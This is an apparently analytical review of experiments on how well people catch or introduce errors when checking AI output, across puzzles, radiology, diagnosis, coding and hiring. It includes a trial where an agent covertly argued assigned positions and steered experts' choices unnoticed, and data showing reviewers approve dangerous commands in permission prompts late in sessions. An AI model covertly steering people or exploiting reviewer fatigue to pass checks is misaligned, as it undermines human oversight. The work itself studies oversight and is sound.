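The correction rate was therefore about 7%, well below the 20% in Shaw and Nave's experiments. One likely reason is that people can work out a puzzle on the spot, but not the colour of a turtle they have never seen. The AI also lowered the share of right answers by 20 points, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

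Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that, and nobody told them whether their answers were correct. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects has some reason to believe one about a film. The researchers acknowledge that people might behave differently if the AI were usually right. The change in confidence is harder to justify. In the experiment that measured it, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, although people with AI got only 10% of answers right.

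### Time pressure and the effort of correcting

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Each person also had one puzzle without the chatbot, on which accuracy was 46.9% with unlimited time and 32.6% with the time limit. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, the time limit lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong.

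The time limit didn't make people consult the chatbot more often. In the pooled results, people who were short of time still rejected about a fifth of its wrong answers, but they replaced only 6.2% with the right one. Some of the failures may be missed deadlines, which the researchers counted as wrong answers. A rushed reviewer may sense that something is wrong without having time to fix it. That suspicion is still useful if the reviewer can flag the output for someone else to correct.

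Time pressure also makes deference more attractive. Among people given 30 seconds, frequent users of the chatbot who got a right answer from it scored more than twice as high as those without the chatbot. A rushed reviewer can therefore reasonably follow the model if it is usually right.

Effort can have a similar effect to time. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) ran an experiment that resembles office review more closely than the puzzles do. They showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted. Participants had to accept the value or mark it as incorrect. The researchers had written the values themselves and put errors in some of them. Each screen also showed the rules for which figures counted.

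Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, of which four had wrong values. Participants judged about 67% of the values correctly, compared with the 43% they would have scored by accepting everything, so checking was worthwhile with suggestions this bad. The 67% measures whether people spotted errors, which is easier than fixing them.

Half of the participants also had to type in the correct value whenever they marked one as incorrect. This group marked fewer values as incorrect, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it. The difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for who the participants were and how long they took.

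In signal-detection terms, the extra typing made people apply a stricter threshold for rejecting anything. If the model is rarely wrong, this could raise overall accuracy, but reviewers would still miss more of its errors. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct the ones they flag, so that flagging an error doesn't create more work for the person who flags it.

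### Why pay seemed to help in one experiment and not in another

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the group given pay and feedback overrode wrong answers about twice as often as the comparison group. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus and saw no meaningful effect on any measure. Marcoccia and colleagues found a small improvement when they paid 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither paid nor deducted anything for declining.

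| Experiment | Pay | Feedback after each answer | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, without and with pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer | Yes | 30.7%, 45.5% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, AI on request | 10 cents gained or lost | No | 10%, 17% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, AI on request, with reminders of the pay | 10 cents gained or lost | No | 11%, 16% |
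| Marcoccia and colleagues, AI always shown | 10 cents gained or lost | No | 7%, 14% |
| Beck and colleagues | £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | No | No meaningful change in errors missed |

Feedback could explain much of the difference. People who follow the chatbot and immediately learn that its answer was wrong have good reason to check after this happens two or three times. Beck and colleagues' participants got no such feedback. For half of them, the AI's values were wrong in all three of the opening tables, but this made no difference to how they treated the next seven, perhaps because they never realised that those values were wrong.

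The bonuses also differed in how much they rewarded effort. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, participants earned money for every puzzle they solved. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, only the top tenth earned a bonus, so an average participant could expect about 7.5 pence and could not know whether more care would be enough. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. They also suggest that people were already doing their best and that some of the errors were too hard for them.

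That points to another difference, in how much effort can achieve. Thinking longer helps with a puzzle. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, pay and feedback raised accuracy without the chatbot from 42.4% to 64.2%, so much of the improvement came from people solving puzzles better in general. Wrong answers from the chatbot seemed to reduce accuracy more in the motivated group, which scored about 19 points lower with them than without the chatbot, compared with about 12 points lower in the comparison group. People who can solve more puzzles have more right answers to lose by deferring. Each person attempted only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the exact gap is uncertain.

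The film questions help separate effort from willingness to doubt the AI. In the last two experiments, pay had no effect on accuracy among people without AI, presumably because trying harder doesn't reveal a detail they never saw, but it raised accuracy among people with AI by five to seven points. So pay without feedback can make people somewhat readier to reject a wrong answer, though it left most of the deference in place. When the AI's answer was always on screen, participants with money at stake answered 14% of the questions correctly, declined 7% and got 79% wrong. At those rates, a person would lose about 39 cents over the six questions under the payment rule, but would lose nothing by declining them all.

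The improvement was about 15 points with pay and feedback and five to seven points with pay alone, which is consistent with feedback causing much of the larger improvement. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the tasks were very different and Shaw and Nave never tested pay and feedback separately. Researchers would need to run the same task with pay only, feedback only, both and neither. The answer matters because employers can easily introduce bonuses, but they can give immediate feedback only when somebody already knows the right answer.

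### Who catches errors, and which errors they catch

Some people defer much more than others. In Shaw and Nave's pooled results, the odds that a person followed a wrong answer instead of correcting it were more than four times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were more likely to correct wrong answers.

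Beck and colleagues found something similar when they surveyed 1,230 of their participants about AI and automation a week before the task. Participants' attitudes predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. Those who were more favourable to AI missed more errors and were less accurate overall.

The evidence that an organisation should choose sceptics as reviewers is weak. The researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. The sceptics also rejected more correct values than the enthusiasts did. This did little harm in an experiment where most of the values were wrong, but the same suspicion could easily do more harm than good with a model that is right 95% of the time.

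Detection also depended on the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of the misspelled or invented figures, such as those with two swapped digits, and about 77% of the values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that took knowledge of the accounting rules to recognise. One table contained a correct value that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Even a careful reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge can therefore have a low correction rate and a high damage rate on the same kind of case.

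The time participants spent on a check was a poor guide to its quality. They took about as long over wrong values as over correct ones, and about as long over tables they misjudged as over those they judged correctly. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants, those who spent longer on the task caught more errors but also rejected more correct values.

### AI help that makes people repeat the model's errors

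The researchers in these experiments either scripted the AI's mistakes or chose questions that would provoke them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) instead studied the ordinary mistakes of two commercial models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. Some questions asked whether an AI had been deceptive or whether a robot's plan was dangerous, and others tested factual or cultural knowledge. Usually three people rated each question, and their most common answer was used as the group's answer.

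Raters who saw no AI output got 62.5% of the questions right, and Sonnet got 65.3%. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all questions, and the reverse held on 15.5%. Always replacing Sonnet's answers with the raters' would have corrected 36.7% of its errors but replaced about 24% of its right answers with wrong ones, for a net loss of 2.8 points (65.3 + 12.7 − 15.5 = 62.5).

Shi and colleagues then tried two ways of helping raters. In one, Sonnet gave three possible answers in random order, each with a brief reason, without marking its top choice. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts, filled in those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater. The table compares the raters' answers with those each model gave on its own. The damage rates can be calculated from the other figures.

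| Raters | Model | Correction rate | Damage rate | Raters' accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | Sonnet | 36.7% | 24% | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| With three possible answers | Sonnet | 20.6% | 16% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Without help | Gemini | 36.2% | 22% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| With the question in parts | Gemini | 21.8% | 11% | 64.5% | 63.4% |

With three possible answers to choose from, raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors, but their overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. When Gemini divided up the question, overall accuracy rose to about a point above the model's own, even though the correction rate fell by 14 points, because raters changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones.

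Whether that is a good trade depends on which errors matter. Raters judging robots' plans got better at recognising safe plans, but worse at recognising dangerous ones, when they were given either three possible answers or the question in parts. They identified 89.7% of dangerous plans without help, 81.2% with three possible answers and 84.9% with the question in parts.

When raters saw the model's preferred answer alongside two alternatives, they seldom chose the right one if the preferred answer was wrong and an alternative was right. In a test of spotting deceptive AI behaviour, they did so 11% of the time, counting only raters who picked one of the three answers. They couldn't see which answer the model preferred, so they weren't following its ranking. The reasons given for the preferred answer may have been more persuasive, or raters may have been prone to the same mistake as the model.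 The other method often left raters little to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts.

Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational. They recruited the raters for each condition in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. For the robot plans, only 11 people rated without help, so a few unusually good raters could have changed the result. But a better or worse group would normally do better or worse on all questions. The raters with help did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, which is the pattern deference would produce.

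The size of the effect is less certain. On two of the eight sets of questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped raters, so their help sometimes contained errors they would not have made alone. On one of those sets, which tested facts, seeing the three possible answers lowered raters' accuracy by 26.3 points. Part of that drop probably came from worse suggestions, and the overall fall in the correction rate may not apply to a model that shows people its best answer.

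The errors of raters who worked alone also correlated less with the models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's errors did with Gemini's (0.60), so a second opinion from a person was more independent than one from another model. Someone who always knew whether to trust the raters or Sonnet would have been right 78.0% of the time, though this is difficult to know in advance. Help that moves people's answers towards the model's reduces the potential benefit of combining the two.

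### Pooled results from many experiments

Older research compares people, AI systems and the two together. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that the losses were in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain. Where the AI was better than people, adding a person often lowered performance, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also recounts.

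Those experiments mostly predate modern chatbots. The same team's later synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), includes newer research and reaches much the same result. People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The individual results vary so widely that the average is little help in judging any particular review step.

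The comparison with "the better of the two" also doesn't always show whether reviewing improves the AI's answers, which is what an organisation needs to know. If people are better than the AI at a task, it compares the pair with people working alone, so a loss doesn't show that reviewing made the AI's answers worse. Only 171 of the 1,955 results that compared people with and without AI came with a measurement of the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether a reviewer improved on the model.

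*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that people can get more from an AI than its answers. People scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher with AI than without it, and they improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone. They also improved with a weak model that scored below the typical person, so the pair probably did better than either would have done separately. How well people worked with AI was only moderately related to how well they solved problems alone. These results are evidence against the idea that people always defer to a chatbot. One possible explanation is that people can do more of their own reasoning when they ask an AI questions while solving a problem than when they judge an answer it has already given.

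### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

In most of these experiments, unlike in a normal review step, participants were answering a question and could get help with it. Only Beck and colleagues' participants had the sole task of accepting or rejecting a value. In the puzzle experiments, people chose when to consult the chatbot, and may have done so mainly when they were stuck. If reviewers had to check every output, more of them would already know the answer, which could raise the correction rate.

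The AI was also wrong far more often than a system an organisation would normally use. It was wrong about half the time in the puzzles, on four of the seven scored emissions tables, and almost always on the films. Shi and colleagues looked for questions on which a model scored below 70%, because people can't add much to a nearly perfect model. They rejected, for example, a test of finding hidden flaws in code because the model got 95.8% right. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the many organisations where AI errors are rare. Research on rare targets suggests that reviewers there would miss a larger share of the errors and reject fewer right answers.

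Participants could lose only small sums by answering wrongly, and nobody would later ask them to explain their answers. Someone who signs off a loan or a diagnosis has more reason to be careful, but also more reason to fear overruling a system that turns out to be right. Many participants were experienced online workers, who may have learned to work quickly. Those in the emissions experiment had typically completed over 500 earlier tasks on the recruitment site. Beck and colleagues doubt that carelessness explains their results, because participants took longer than expected and some wrote to say they found the work motivating.

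The puzzles are a special case because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people find tempting. A model's mistakes in a contract or a piece of code may be easier to notice, or much harder to find because they are buried in pages of plausible text. The experiments were also limited to a single session with seven puzzles, so they can't show whether people who use the same tool for months learn where it tends to fail or stop checking after a long run of correct answers. Shaw and Nave raise this as an open question.

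## Experiments in which professionals check AI work

Professionals know the subject, unlike most participants in the experiments with the public. A radiologist may notice that a suggested reading doesn't fit the image, and an experienced programmer may see that a line of code can't do what the task requires. This knowledge should raise the correction rate, but its effect on the damage rate is harder to predict, because experts may recognise good advice more easily but may also trust themselves too much.

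### Experience in reading images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues studied the effect of experience. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first ten of these supposed AI ratings were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table shows the break-even formula applied to the results.

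| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

The very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, but they still failed to correct more than half. When the suggestion was right, all three groups gave a wrong rating in nearly a fifth of cases, regardless of experience, perhaps partly because radiologists often disagree about neighbouring points on the scale. At these rates, even the very experienced radiologists' ratings would have been less accurate than the AI's suggestions if the AI was right more than about 72% of the time. But that group had only five radiologists, and all of them were reading test images, unlike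 the radiologists in later trials of AI in screening programmes.

Deference looks much rarer in a pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 trained participants to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Participants abandoned an initially correct estimate after wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%, but performed better overall with the AI. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make their effects worse.

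The 7% can't be compared directly with the mammography results. It counts only judgements that started out right and became wrong, so it leaves out errors that the participant and the AI shared. Participants had also formed an estimate before they saw the advice, so they could compare the two.

### Physicians who can consult a chatbot

Language models give physicians a diagnosis and an argument for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of such advice with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, which included critical evaluation of their output.

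Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical references. Half of the physicians had access to recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians then scored each participant's diagnostic reasoning without knowing the participant's group.

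Physicians scored 84.9% on average with sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, a gap of 11.6 points. The trial's main result is a larger difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), which comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other influences on the scores. With only 22 physicians in each group, such an adjustment can easily move the result by two or three points. The simple gap is well inside the confidence interval, so both figures support the same conclusion.

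In the trial, physicians' leading diagnoses were correct 90.5% of the time with sound advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. Those averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors did no harm in those cases, the whole 14.4-point drop came from the other three, where accuracy would have fallen by about 29 points, to about 62%.

This 62% correction rate is far higher than the roughly 20% in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Some physicians may not have consulted the wrong advice, so 62% probably overstates how often they recognized that it was wrong. Physicians who were offered a correct recommendation for every case still got 9.5% of their leading diagnoses wrong. If we treat 62% as the correction rate and 9.5% as the damage rate, the break-even accuracy is about 87%.

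Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, not a bias specific to machines. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also do worse. The trial can't rule this out, because nobody received the same wrong diagnoses from a person. It also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than with none.

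The objection is a strong criticism of the term "automation bias". It matters less to a hospital that wants to know how many of a model's errors its physicians will miss, because those errors affect patients whatever the psychological cause. But it does matter for choosing a remedy. If any plausible suggestion has this effect, teaching them about the weaknesses of language models may not help much, and the hospital might do better to change when or how physicians see the advice. The trial can't show how much the 20-hour course helped, because every participant had taken it. Other researchers have since tested nudges for physicians.

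### Learning from evidence that the AI is wrong

A professional who uses a system every day might eventually learn where it fails. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would learn this from their patients' results. In their first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately found out whether the patient recovered.

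The labels were meaningless. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that worked: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
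| Drug that worked: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices helped to make the labels look right. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and about 17 of the other 30. At a 70% recovery rate, about 19 treated patients recovered in the first group and 12 in the second. A physician who remembered the number of recoveries would think the AI was right, but working out the recovery rates would show that they were about the same. The drug worked, so by leading physicians to withhold it, the label prevented about five recoveries per physician in the second group.

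Sixty patients is a small sample. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone would often produce a 14-point difference in recovery rates, so a physician who began reasonably confident in the labels could justifiably keep some of that confidence. The results for the useless drug are much harder to excuse, because the average physician treated about 35 patients and left about 25 untreated, which is enough to rule out an effect as large as the ratings implied.

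These results also limit what we can expect from feedback. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more of the chatbot's errors when they got immediate feedback and a bonus. The physicians also got immediate feedback, but they couldn't tell from a single recovery whether a label was correct. They had to compare the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients under both labels, and the less often they treated a group, the less they learned about the drug's effect on it. Much professional feedback is incomplete in this way. A loan officer, for example, sees which approved borrowers repay but never learns whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

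In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug. Attitudes did predict performance in Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions tables. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found that members of the general public were misled in basically the same way, so medical training didn't seem to remove the problem.

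But the task gave physicians little chance to use that training, because the disease was invented and they knew nothing about each patient except the label. In practice, a patient's history might give a physician reason to doubt the label. Nobody told the physicians whether the system had been validated, and the researchers think they probably assumed it had been. No group received the labels from a person or worked without labels, so the experiments can't show how much of the effect was specific to AI.

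### Analysts whose choices have no right answer

The medical experiments measured deference by planting errors, but this isn't possible for many professional decisions because they have several defensible answers. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who give their work to an AI agent still make these decisions themselves. Anthropic tested this assumption in a trial published in October 2026.

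In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 people who practise causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to offer its voluntary advisory service to every farm or discontinue it. Participants worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then wrote a recommendation.

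The analysis depended on four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out together with the final recommendation:

| Decision | One defensible option | Another |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for the money spent on operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time | Direct comparison with statistical adjustment |
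| Which farms to assess | Those enrolled in the service | All members |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |

For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted that position. Participants didn't know the agent had an assigned side.

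People in the trial chose the agent's side 86% of the time, but they would have done so 50% of the time by chance, so the agent changed fewer than 86% of the decisions. The trial's estimate of the effect is 72 percentage points, the difference between how often people chose an option when the agent favoured it (86%) and when it favoured the alternative (about 14%). That is equivalent to the agent determining 72 of every 100 choices and having no influence on the other 28.

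Timing seems to have mattered. The agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position on 77% of the decisions, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report by the German trade site KIberblick. On 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even when participants had already chosen a side, 60% switched if the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. This result rests on fewer decisions because the agent usually gave its preference first.

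Expertise didn't clearly help. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably predicted who would resist the agent's influence. This differs from the mammography result, probably because the decisions were of different kinds. An experienced radiologist can recognise a wrong rating, but the agent's choice wasn't wrong, so statistical knowledge couldn't reveal an error. The participants also knew less about farming than about the methods, and knowing more about farming might have given them reasons to prefer one measure of productivity.

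The trial therefore measures deference, not lost accuracy, and gives no correction rate or damage rate. Accepting the agent's defensible option may have been a sensible way to save time, and participants may have found its arguments convincing, as they might a colleague's. Their explanations are more worrying because they gave little sign of where the choices came from. When justifying their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

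The effect on that recommendation is less certain. Assigning the agent a side on whether to expand or discontinue the service shifted the result by 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But the agent's assigned preferences on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the decisions to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common decision. This analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense because each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%. A manager reviewing only the final report would find nothing to correct, since every step in it is defensible.

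Analysts who used the agent also made far fewer serious errors and finished faster. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 新智元, reports that only 11 analysts worked without AI and that they chose to do so. Both facts weaken the comparison. The percentages correspond to about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50, and people who avoid AI may differ from the others in skill or in how they work, so the agent may not have caused the whole difference.

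Still, a gap this large suggests that the agent helped where the analysis had right answers and steered analysts where it did not. An organisation that counted only errors would see the benefit without noticing the influence on analysts' choices. That influence could matter a great deal if many analysts use the same model. KIberblick reports that the agent made the same five choices in 91% of runs when it was not assigned a side. Ten teams could then reach the same conclusion because they all accepted the same defaults, and readers might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

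An ordinary agent may influence people less than this one did, because the researchers had told it to argue for one side. They used a single task with artificial data, nearly a third of participants had at most two years of analysis experience, and the team registered its analysis plan after the first 17 people had started. Because of these limits, the exact figure of 86% may not hold for other work. They are unlikely to account for an effect of 72 points, though, since coin flips determined the preferences of each participant's agent.

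### Where programmers' checks fail

Code usually has right and wrong answers, and a programmer can test it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people checking an agent's code to find out at what point errors got past them. Participants needed only basic Python. Seven rated themselves advanced, 23 intermediate and six beginners, so the results apply to people of varying skill, not specifically to professional developers.

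Each participant completed six short tasks. In two of them, the agent's code had a hidden defect but still passed the automatic checks that every solution had to pass. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could find the defect by reading the code, or by entering a charge with an equal refund and noticing that the balance wasn't zero. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal it.

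The researchers had usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with hidden defects. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%). The table shows where the other 43 attempts failed.

| What went wrong | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied only on the automatic checks | 6 |
| Did further checks, but only general ones | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
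| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Few failures came from doing nothing, since participants did something beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 attempts. They most often failed because they never asked what in particular might be wrong. They reran an example that already worked, or told the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. When they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, they fixed it in 26 of 35 attempts. Requiring reviewers to perform some check would therefore have prevented few of these failures. Listing the untested requirements might have prevented more, because one participant found a defect after noticing that the supplied example didn't cover upper-case and lower-case text.

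More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups were small, so their percentages are imprecise, but the direction matches the mammography results. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Participants seldom realised they had missed something, and rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of failed attempts. Time was a better sign of success. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it. They also spent a larger share of the successful attempts without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who monitored clicks and keystrokes might therefore think the more careful reviewers were idle.

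The correction rate rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. More of them recognised the defect, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the increase. Another result suggests that suspicion fades quickly. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task in which the automatic checks had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, reviewers of a model that rarely fails would be less suspicious most of the time.

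The tasks were short. Detection ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, so the average could be very different for other defects. The researchers also chose defects that the automatic checks would miss. In practice, good tests would catch some errors before review, leaving reviewers with fewer but probably harder ones.

Professionals doing a longer task faced a similar trade-off between finishing and checking. Ma and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science as they used an agent to complete a hiring test from a large US company (*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*). Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often divided the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant completing less. With only 20 participants, the study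 is better evidence of how people work than of how often errors get through. But it suggests that expertise may add less when employers reward the amount of finished work, because experts then have a reason to stop checking.

### Review that wastes good advice

Most of these experiments tested whether people rejected AI errors. Professionals can also reject correct output or make it worse, and this does more harm as models improve. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes a study of radiologists by Moehring and collaborators. The AI tool performed better than two-thirds of the radiologists, but access to its predictions did not improve their performance on average. They often overrode the tool when it was confident.

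Deferring more would have helped these radiologists when the tool was confident and right, but they had trouble identifying those cases. General advice to be more sceptical or more trusting would not solve this problem.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) describes a Yale trial in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks typical of their work with one of 13 language models. Newer models helped them finish faster. Better models also produced better work when working alone, but once people had reviewed and used the output, the final work was no better than with weaker models.

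If final quality stays the same while the model improves, the human contribution must shrink by as much as the model gains. Suppose the final work scores 70 points whichever model people use. They add ten points to the work of a model that would score 60 alone and take ten away from the work of one that would score 80. This can happen even if people edit the same way in both cases, because the better model's work contains more good material that their edits can damage. People might also stop improving a document once it seems good enough, or cut strong material to make it fit their own approach. Editing guidelines might help people who remove good material, but would do little for those who aim for a fixed standard.

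Goulas and colleagues found that graders treated identical advice differently when it was labelled as coming from an AI. The label didn't depend on whether the advice was right, so it couldn't help graders separate good advice from bad. A label that makes reviewers more suspicious in general will tend to raise both the correction rate and the damage rate. There are good reasons for the common recommendation to tell reviewers when something came from an AI, but an organisation can't assume that this will make the review more accurate.

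### Reviewers as a safeguard against discrimination

Organisations also rely on reviewers to stop unfair decisions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers do this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an experiment with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair.

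The professionals were equally likely to follow the biased AI and the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the biased system. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected them.

Deference is only part of the explanation. A reviewer can sometimes see that a diagnosis doesn't fit a patient, but discrimination often becomes visible only across many decisions. If a system slightly favours men, each recommendation to hire a man may look reasonable to a reviewer who sees one applicant at a time. Even an attentive reviewer could miss the pattern, while a simple comparison of recommendations for men and women with similar qualifications might reveal it.

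Participants' motives also seemed to affect their decisions. In interviews after the experiment, they said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. A bank employee who sees their job as picking the most profitable borrowers may notice that a recommendation is unfair and still approve it. Getting better at spotting unfairness would not change that decision unless the bank also made clear that fairness is a reason to overrule the system.

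## Records and reported failures from systems in use

If a bank employee approved an unfair recommendation from a model, the bank's records would show an ordinary approval. An organisation that uses human review usually knows what share of outputs its reviewers approve, and perhaps how long each review takes and how many decisions are later reversed. It seldom knows the right answer for each item or what would have happened without review, so it can't calculate how often reviewers correct wrong outputs or how often they replace right ones with wrong ones.

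### What a 95% approval rate can mean

Suppose two offices each use a model to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The first has a good model and a reviewer who studies every answer. The second has a worse model and a reviewer who reads none of the answers but reverses every twentieth one to look diligent.

| | Careful reviewer | Reviewer who reads nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the model | 50 | 200 |
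| Wrong answers reversed | 45 | 10 |
| Right answers reversed | 5 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Right answers before review | 950 | 800 |
| Right answers after review | 990 | 770 |

Review removes most of the errors in the first office and adds 30 in the second, but the approval rate is the same in both. Time per item can show that the second reviewer approved material too quickly to have read it. It can't show that the first reviewer was careful, because people can spend a long time on a page without finding the error. Later reversals depend on somebody noticing a mistake and having a reason to report it.

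### Permission prompts in coding agents

The coding agent Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Anthropic suggests that many users click through the prompts by reflex. The two rates alone don't establish this. Most commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a plan contains more that a user might want to change, so a user who read prompts and plans with equal care would still reject plans more often.

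In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users reject about 3% of all prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands about that often, they could hardly tell dangerous commands from harmless ones late in a session.

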